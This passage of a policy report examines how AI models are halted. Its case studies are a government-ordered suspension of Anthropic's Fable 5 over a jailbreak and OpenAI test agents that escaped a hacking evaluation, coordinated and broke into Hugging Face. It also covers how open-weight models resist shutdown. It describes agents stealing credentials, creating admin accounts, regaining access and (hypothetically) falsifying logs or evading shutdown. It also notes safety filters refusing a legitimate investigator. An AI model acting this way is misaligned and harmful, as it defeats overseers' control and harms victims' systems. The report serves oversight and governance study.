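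Microsoft's customers paid for Fable 5 through their Azure accounts, but the model probably ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, which dates from November 2026, lists Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only under an option that uses this infrastructure, called "Hosted on Anthropic". The arrangement was probably the same in June, because Verdict reported that the option used to be called Foundry Preview, and Microsoft's June documentation listed Fable 5 as a preview. Versions of Claude hosted on Azure became generally available only at the end of June, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

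Anthropic does not appear to have kept Mythos 5 running even in a restricted deployment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, and the AWS notice names both models. All other Claude models stayed available. Anthropic's wording implies that these included Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model.

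To people using Fable 5, the halt looked like a fault. Running sessions began failing, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026). GitLab, which offers several AI models inside its software for programmers, still listed Fable 5 on its menu after the model was withdrawn. GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026) reports that everyone who chose it got an error, and that error rates stayed high until engineers removed it from the menu. Users had to pick another model by hand. The web hosting company Netlify reported failing requests at 4:25 the next morning, 11 hours after the order, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

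GitLab and Netlify passed their customers' requests on to Anthropic's model, so the requests failed once Anthropic withdrew access, and neither company had to do anything for the halt to work. Officials therefore did not need a list of everyone who resold Fable 5. The failed requests also confirmed from outside Anthropic that the model had stopped responding.

Withdrawing access to a model does not stop every copy of it. Anthropic kept the weights and continued testing Fable 5 with the government during the suspension.

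### Why an order about foreigners stopped the model for everyone

Lutnick's directive required government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. American officials apply a "deemed export" standard, under which giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it. The requirement therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

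An AI provider may know the country of a customer's credit card or internet address, but neither establishes citizenship. A French engineer living in Chicago, for example, would look American by both measures. Citizenship is even harder to determine for business accounts, because a company may send every employee's requests with the same API key, and only its personnel department knows each employee's citizenship.

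The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Switching the model off for everyone was therefore the only sure way to comply. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so screening them by location or asking them to declare their nationality would have left many violations even with a small error rate. If a check caught 99.9 per cent of 100 million foreign users, 100,000 would still get through.

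Anthropic stored Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse, which it did not do for the other Claude models in Copilot, according to GitHub (2026). It could therefore see what people had asked the model to do, but not their citizenship. Anthropic might have been able to use those records to enforce an order aimed at particular uses, or at accounts that had tried the jailbreak, without affecting most customers.

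Nationality was also a poor proxy for danger. Read literally, the order would have left the jailbreak available to American criminals while cutting off a Canadian hospital's security team. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so the additional restrictions fell mainly on people in allied and neutral countries and on foreigners living in the United States.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says companies now need to consider whether to control access by users' nationality. Such controls would allow a narrower halt next time, but AI companies would have to check identity documents for enormous numbers of people, and resellers would have to pass on the results.

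Less intrusive records can solve part of the problem. In November 2026 Google Cloud released optional labels that let a reseller attach an anonymous identifier to each of its users' requests. If one user breaks the rules, Google can act against that user and leave the rest of the reseller's project running. The labels would help with an order to stop particular misusers, but they would not have helped Anthropic comply in June because they cover only some of Google's own models and do not record nationality.

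### Amazon's several roles

Amazon, which is also Anthropic's host, reseller and competitor, had invested at least $13 billion in the company since 2023, according to Herrera and Nolan. As one of the first Glasswing partners, Amazon could use Mythos to find flaws in its own software. One Amazon engineer said some colleagues joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never having tried Fable 5.

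These roles gave Amazon conflicting interests. As an investor, it stood to lose if Anthropic's best product disappeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. It lost sales as a reseller but might have gained some as a competitor. Amazon also hosts systems for banks and government agencies that a capable hacking tool could threaten, which is a good reason to report a jailbreak regardless of the effect on Anthropic.

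There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted the model withdrawn. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of frontier models from all developers, and Herrera and Nolan consider it unclear whether he expected export controls. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. It then reduced its involvement in the negotiations.

The call was probably not the only cause, either. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Nolan (2026) lists both Jassy's warning and concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order.

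A large host can help with detection because it has staff who can test a model and a chief executive who can reach a cabinet member the same day. But it also has conflicting interests, so its reports need independent checking. It is unclear how far the government checked Amazon's findings before acting. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong.

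### The dispute over the danger

Officials believed the jailbreak gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. One told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the standard set by Mythos. The official added that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first so that the government could strengthen its own defences.

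Officials also distrusted Anthropic. According to the White House, the company had given a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos a few weeks earlier. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes an official who complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable 5 anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic at first refused to do anything about Amazon's report. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue, and said that it had withdrawn the foreign organisation's access without being threatened with export controls. Anthropic maintained that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

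Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak did not matter much. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had not heard of any jailbreak leading to harm. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over such a narrow problem, no frontier company could release anything new. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* cites a Reuters report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already told officials that the issue was limited and specific.

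Later tests strengthened Anthropic's argument. Amazon's report included a case in which Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same case on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot, and all eight could produce such code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

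Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon had reported, so they could not rule out a wider jailbreak that nobody had yet found. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one. The government never published its evidence or the directive. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the directive's legal basis is also unstated, and a specialist at the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground".

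Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Such a process might have shortened the argument on 12 June, because the company would have known in advance what evidence could trigger a halt and who should receive its own.

### What the halt cost

Anthropic's status page listed the suspension for 19 days, longer than any other incident in the past year, according to Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?*. On the fifteenth day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the loss of a leading model as "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had to switch models at short notice, and sometimes rewrite settings or instructions they had just finished.

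Still, the withdrawal did limited damage because it came so early. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few can have depended on it, and most could return to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. Unlike the cloud failures, the withdrawal did not cut anyone off from email or a bank account. Halting a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would be much more disruptive, particularly if the order also covered the older models that customers would switch to.

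The commercial risk to Anthropic was larger. Investors had just valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed to go public. Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company. That seems too strong in hindsight, but the fear was reasonable while nobody knew how long the controls would last.

Foreign governments had reason to be alarmed because the order treated citizens of US allies like those of any other foreign country. Many of those governments had been asking for Mythos to secure their own software. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, with President Trump in the room, Amodei reportedly urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. Allies had just seen the US government remove an American model in one evening. An ally that had built its defences on such a model might reasonably prefer one it could run on its own machines, even a weaker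 one, which would make a future halt harder to carry out.

American developers drew a similar conclusion about the government's power. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the country now had "a de-facto licensing regime". Perez writes that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, under protest.

### How Fable 5 came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington the weekend after the order. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Both sides eventually accepted a more modest condition, under which Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers) to recognise the reported jailbreak.

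Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

The classifier's 99 per cent success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic could notice the repeated attempts and close the account. The classifier is also trained on one known technique, so its success rate against a new one could be quite different.

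With this improvement, the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Before the halt, Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, and some users had complained.

Access returned in steps:

1. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
2. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.
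3. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own website, programming tools and developer service.
4. The cloud marketplaces followed. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock the same day, and Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry came soon after.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, thus came back first. It was the more dangerous of the two, but it had a short list of approved customers, so officials could decide on access one organisation at a time. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting on 30 June. Fable 5 had to wait until the government was satisfied with the model itself, because nobody could sort its users any better than on the day of the order.

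Lutnick announced on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, computing power for its tests, and quicker reports of serious jailbreaks. The company began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities beyond existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, needed little skill to use, and was easy to find. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. If the two sides had agreed on such a scale in May, they would have known which facts were relevant to their dispute.

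Perez observes that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged, evidence-based return. Amazon's servers took hours to restart in October 2025 because the software was overloaded, while Fable 5 took more than two weeks because the two sides first had to agree on what would make it safe enough. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce. Without agreed conditions for a return, a developer has more reason to resist the next order because it cannot tell whether it will lose its model for a day or a year.

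### How much the few hosts mattered

The government halted Fable 5 with a single letter to its developer, Anthropic. The small number of cloud companies made some difference, because Anthropic had only a few marketplaces to deal with. But GitLab and Netlify lost the model without anyone instructing them, and so would fifty more resellers like them. Control of the model mattered more than ownership of the machines, because Anthropic had not released the weights publicly and could withdraw access, or ask others to, everywhere the model was offered.

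Stopping the model at the model service also avoided disrupting the cloud companies' other customers. AWS filed its notice under Bedrock in Northern Virginia, and it helped that the region was not having another outage like the one in October 2025.

If Anthropic had refused, officials would have had to order Amazon, Google and perhaps others separately to stop serving a company they had invested billions in. Meanwhile, Anthropic's routing software might have moved requests to whichever host had not yet complied. Because there were so few hosts, officials could probably have reached all of them within hours, but nobody has tested whether the hosts would have obeyed or how quickly they could have acted against the developer's wishes.

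Fable 5 did nothing to stay online. It had not escaped Anthropic's control, and nobody had shown that it was causing harm at the time. Access ended more than a day after Jassy's warning and nine hours after the first telephone demand, which was quick for a government. An agent trying to avoid a shutdown could have used those nine hours to open accounts elsewhere or start programs on other people's computers, and withdrawing it from the marketplaces would not have shut down either.

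## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The US government knew which company to write to when it wanted Fable 5 withdrawn. A month later, on 13 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, shut hundreds of AI agents out of its servers without knowing whose they were. It announced the intrusion on 16 July. The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack and had not realised that some agents had left the test environment and broken into another company. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test on 20 July.

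OpenAI began stopping the runs less than six hours after an alert drew its attention to the test, and nearly all the delay came before the alert.

### How many agents took part

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the models' full abilities.

Early reports described a single agent, as in the headlines *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (FBC News, 2026). Later in July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* attributed the intrusion to two agents, apparently confusing them with the two models involved.

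The real number was far higher. OpenAI let researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

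These agents had much the same reason to cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Copies of one model that meet the same obstacle may misbehave together, so anyone who finds one such agent should look for others.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the researchers classed as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The remaining agents kept working inside Hugging Face's systems for another day and a half.

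### The timeline

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last recorded action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Stage of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run commands on machines rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | Harm begins |
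| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract private data from Hugging Face | Harm continues |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts the agents' access | Detecting, at the victim |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | Locating |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Locating |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security software raises an alert about its own systems | Detecting, at the source |
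| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | Deciding, ordering and executing |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence; OpenAI blocks new runs of the test | Locating and executing |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Notice to others |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report all work by the research model's family shut down | Executing |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model that it had missed | Verifying |

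OpenAI began stopping the runs 10 days and 9 hours after the first commands on the Modal customer's machines. Only 5 hours and 34 minutes of that time, about 2 per cent, came after the alert on 19 July. The halt took about 20 days if measured to the shutdown of the last known version, although OpenAI does not say whether that version had taken part in the attack.

The starting point is debatable. In May, agents working on an unrelated task used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

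### Blocking the agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also contacted Modal to have the agents locked out of the customer's machines, which they had used as a base.

None of this stopped the models. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found its access failing, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait. Agents in OpenAI's research environment kept running for six more days, and by 19 July some had gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own systems. The block only contained the agents' activity, as did the accidental disconnection of Azure's West US region that month.

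A victim can usually act quickly because it controls its own systems, but each victim has to act separately. In an update to its July statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it was notifying the services' owners.

Hugging Face was also slow to detect the intrusion. Agents extracted data for about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend, before the last recorded action. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had produced warnings, but nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

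### Why finding the source took a week

On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether it was an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. An official who wanted to halt the model that day would not have known which developer to call, or whether any developer could switch it off.

Hugging Face's evidence included a clue to the source of the intrusion, the name of an OpenAI server, though neither company has said when Hugging Face noticed it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.) The two companies were therefore in touch at least three days before either realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

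OpenAI and Hugging Face found the link between their investigations almost by accident. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. The companies then found that the same storage account appeared in both investigations.

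The alert concerned agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody had traced the attack from Hugging Face back to OpenAI, and OpenAI began stopping the runs before it knew about the connection. If the agents had not interfered with OpenAI's systems, they might have kept running until their computing budgets ran out.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and says it then finished in hours what would usually take days. Investigators who rely on the same few AI companies could all be blocked in the same way during an emergency, so they need an alternative ready beforehand.

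One case cannot establish how long such a search normally takes. OpenAI kept detailed records, contacted the victim and admitted responsibility, none of which a criminal group would be likely to do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A hostile operator could be much harder to find. But this was an internal test without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, so the same behaviour in a commercial service might have been discovered sooner.

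The account of OpenAI's response also comes mainly from OpenAI's own report. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response from their investigation. Their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read the records.

### The halt that OpenAI decided against

OpenAI could have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June its security software detected suspicious activity in the research environment. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

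A week later the agents' activity overloaded an internal server and caused an outage. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and repaired the flaw they had used. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July.

In June, then, OpenAI had detected the activity and located its source, but the halt failed at the decision stage. The alert may have looked less serious because hacking is expected in a hacking test. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs could have prompted an earlier response.

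Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to stop all tests of a given type across the company, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. It estimates that its current monitoring, in which software reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident.

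### Stopping the runs and checking for leftovers

The agents did more damage in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdown on 19 July. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. One agent solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before staff began shutting down the runs.

Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had left behind. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 file stores that they had used for messages. The day before, agents running on a different internal model had used login material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this episode. To verify a halt, staff therefore have to search for working credentials and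 unfamiliar accounts as well as running copies.

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found a version that staff had missed, possibly because it handled little traffic. If a developer can overlook a copy on its own machines, an outside authority could easily overlook one too.

### Who could have shut down the machines

The activity ran in several places, and no single company controlled them all.

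| Place | Its role | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research environment | The agents' test runs | OpenAI, or its cloud host if it rented the machines |
| A customer's machines at Modal | A base for reaching Hugging Face | The customer or Modal |
| Hugging Face's servers | Commands and programs that the agents had started | Hugging Face |
| An account at an unnamed storage service | Storage for stolen data and tools | The account's owner or the service |

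OpenAI could end the agents' runs, but not the programs they had started on other companies' servers. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Modal could have cut off that customer's machines without affecting OpenAI.

OpenAI has not named the cloud company that hosted its research environment. Willison's summary of the conference talk mentions credentials from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing secrets, but the technical report identifies one affected machine by a code in the format Amazon uses for its virtual servers. OpenAI may have been using both companies.

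### What a cloud host could have seen

A cloud host knows which customer rents each machine and can usually record the addresses the machine contacts and the commands that reach the control plane. It cannot normally read encrypted traffic. Whether it may look inside a customer's machines depends on its contract and local law.

The records that OpenAI's cloud host could see might not have looked alarming. OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face, and AI companies routinely download large files from it. When agents changed the network settings in OpenAI's cloud account on 19 July, they used valid credentials, so the host could easily have assumed that OpenAI's staff had made the changes. OpenAI was better placed to judge because it knew what the test was supposed to do.

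Having few hosts to ask could have helped investigators if they had needed to trace the connections. They could have asked every large cloud company at once which customer contacted a particular address at a particular time. If four companies each take a day to answer, asking them all at once takes one day instead of four.

But some of the traffic passed through Modal and small public websites, and concentration among the hyperscalers does not reduce the number of such intermediaries. Noze's account suggests that Amazon hosted some of Hugging Face's affected servers. Even if Amazon also hosted OpenAI's agents, it might have seen in its records only two customers exchanging data with Modal.

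The search probably did not need a cloud host. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had contacted Hugging Face directly from an OpenAI server, and Hugging Face had that server's name in its evidence. Comparing records when OpenAI called on 17 July might have saved three days. Perez notes that neither this stop nor the withdrawal of Fable 5 relied on a dedicated system of AI governance. No established procedure required Hugging Face to send its evidence to AI developers, or the developers to check their own agents against it.

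## Open-weight and privately licensed models outside the large clouds

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running in its own research environment. If the attackers had been using an open-weight model, as Hugging Face thought possible on 16 July, no developer could have switched it off. The problem is milder when a developer licenses a closed model to a company that runs it on its own machines.

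Open-weight models are now capable enough that their use outside the large clouds matters. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. It was the closest he had seen an open-weight model come to the frontier. By 5 November anyone could download the weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

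### Where Mistral Large 4 can run

The Paris company Mistral offered Mistral Large 4 only through its own service for the first three weeks. On 29 October, as KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports, the company put the weights on Hugging Face, so the model could then spread to many more hosts.

| Where a copy runs | Who can stop it | What an official has to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own service | Mistral | Nothing more |
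| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | That Microsoft offers the model |
| Servers rented from a smaller cloud | The customer or the cloud company | Which customer is running it |
| A company's own servers | The company | That the company has a copy |
| A powerful personal computer | Its owner | Who and where the owner is |

Microsoft (2026) announced on the day of the release that it was the first cloud provider to offer the model. Mistral also advertises its models for use on customers' premises or in their private cloud accounts. Two smaller clouds that rent out AI chips, Spheron and Vultr, have published instructions for running the previous version, Mistral Large 3. The instructions in Vultr's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* amount to a single command. Mistral's entry in Dell's model catalogue lists a compatible Dell server for companies that prefer to buy the hardware.

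The copies can also be in any country. The French company Mistral lists two models from the Chinese developer Z.ai beside its own in its documentation, so its service can run Chinese models. An American cloud also runs a French model.

Mistral's licence gives the company some idea of who hosts its model commercially. According to KIberblick, the model is free to use until somebody sells hosting of it. Companies that follow the licence would therefore need an agreement with Mistral before selling hosting, and an official could ask Mistral for their names. Those names would not include criminals, who would ignore the licence, or companies that run the model only for their own staff.

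### One server for one copy

A model needs enough memory to hold its weights, and the amount depends on how precisely the computer stores each number. At 4 bits per parameter, which is half a byte, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB.

One server can therefore hold a copy with more than half its memory left over. Real files are somewhat larger than the simple sum because Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters and compression methods store some of them more precisely than others. *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes software for running models locally, lists the actual sizes. The last row of the table uses the size Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* for an earlier Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

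| Version | File size | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, 8-bit | 1,115 GB | Slightly more than one eight-chip H200 server |
| Mistral Large 4, 4-bit | 605 GB | One such server, with 523 GB to spare |
| Mistral Large 4, smallest | 233 GB | A Mac Studio desktop computer with 256 GB |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1,560 GB | Two eight-chip H200 servers |

The 8-bit file would fit on one server but leave only 13 GB for working memory, and Unsloth recommends 1.2 TB in total. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral's own compressed version runs on only four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips.

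Compression reduces quality somewhat. In Unsloth's tests, the 4-bit version predicted the same next word, or part of a word, as the original 97.8 per cent of the time, and the smallest version did so 90.6 per cent of the time. A different prediction is not always worse, but the differences can add up over an agent's long tasks. The desktop version would also be slow, but it would still let someone run a trillion-parameter model at home without any cloud company having a record of it.

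### Why many agents need a cluster

Each agent needs its own working memory because the server stores intermediate results for everything the agent has read and written so far. The amount depends heavily on the length of the task. If it were 5 GB per agent, an invented figure, the 523 GB left over on one server would support about 100 agents at once, and 10,000 agents would need 100 servers, with 800 chips in total.

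Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing weights does not by itself spread a capability widely. Running a model at scale takes specialised chips, which most people cannot afford and which usually sit in large clusters. Governments can therefore intervene where the chips are.

Such a cluster could still be hard to find. At roughly 10 kilowatts per server, its 100 servers would draw about one megawatt. The 60 data centres that disconnected from Virginia's grid in July 2024 were drawing an average of 25 megawatts each, so 10,000 agents could run in a small part of one ordinary data centre without the power company noticing. Customer records are a more promising way to find the cluster, since few customers rent 800 AI chips at once.

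An operator could avoid standing out by renting ten servers from each of ten cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues describe the same tactic for training, where a developer splits one large job among several clouds to stay below a regulatory threshold. They expect this to be hard to detect unless the cloud companies share information. Agents are even easier to split up than a training job because they can work separately without constantly exchanging data.

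A dangerous operation may also need far fewer than 10,000 agents. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If Mistral Large 4 could do the same work, seven servers would be enough to run 700 agents, on the same assumption about memory. The cluster argument is fairly reassuring about a company-sized workforce of agents, but much less so about a small, skilled group of attackers.

### Why a release is hard to reverse

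Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after releasing it. Withdrawing an open-weight model after three days would accomplish little. The 605 GB version of Mistral Large 4 takes about 80 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Hugging Face could delete Mistral's page, but Unsloth separately offers ten compressed versions, and deleting those too would not affect the copies people already have.

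Barnett and colleagues conclude that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very challenging once the public has them. The time to stop a dangerous open-weight model is therefore before its release, and Mistral and Moonshot both took some precautions. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) describes a plan for about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before the weights' release. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

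Mistral also trained its model to refuse harmful requests. In Mistral's own tests, the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious requests related to hacking, more than any other open model it measured. Refusals protect less well when the user has the weights. Anthropic can close the account of someone who keeps trying to get past Claude's safeguards, but someone with a private copy of a model can keep trying. That person can also train the model further until it stops refusing. Barnett and colleagues list models that resist such retraining among the safeguards that governments would want, but consider the technology so immature that it has no working prototypes. Moonshot's approach is probably harder to undo, since an attacker would have to supply the missing training.

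### Closed weights on somebody else's machines

In the Brown University paper, a mid-sized company built a hacking agent from licensed closed weights and runs it in a colocation building. This arrangement falls between a commercial service and an open release. The public cannot download the weights, and the model's developer presumably knows who its licensees are. But as Colgan and colleagues describe the deal, the model's developer has no operational control over the agent or the hardware.

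The licensee's requests never leave the leased machines, so the developer cannot see them or stop them by cancelling an API key. The developer can end the licence, but must then rely on the licensee to comply or on a court to enforce the termination.

The company itself could normally shut the agent down, but it sees no reason to because the agent falsifies its logs. Even if the company became suspicious, it would have no complete list of the agent's credentials to cancel. Colgan and colleagues distinguish such a loss of control from misuse and ordinary breakdowns, in which officials can order a responsible owner to act. Here the owner might be willing to follow an order, but could do so only to the extent that it still controls the agent.

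The colocation operator is better placed to halt the agent. Once investigators have traced the attacks to the building, it can turn off the leased racks, which stops the agent unless copies exist elsewhere. The licensed model is therefore much easier to halt than an open-weight one once it has been found, though finding it could take just as long.

A developer could demand better terms before handing over the weights. The contract could require a contact who answers at any hour, independent checks of the agent's logs, and software that shuts the model down unless the developer renews its permission every day. The last idea resembles Nitzberg's keep-alive signal, but whoever controls the machines can remove the check, and that might include the agent. Barnett and colleagues suggest models that run only on specific hardware, which would be a sturdier protection, but they class this idea as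 immature, along with models that resist retraining.

### Networks with no off switch

In all these cases, each copy runs on machines that belong to an identifiable person or company. Kryś and colleagues examine a possible future in which one model runs across many people's machines and nobody is in charge.

They separate two ideas that policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates work across several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, volunteers or small companies contribute machines over the internet without a central coordinator. Both commonly work as follows:

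1. Each group of machines receives a copy of the model and a different share of the training data.
2. Each group trains its copy separately for a while.
3. The groups exchange what they have learned and combine it, then start again.

Traditionally, the third step happens so often that the machines need extremely fast connections inside one building. Newer algorithms can cut the traffic by a factor of about 500. When the start-up Prime Intellect and its contributors trained a model called INTELLECT-1, they exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so ordinary internet connections were fast enough.

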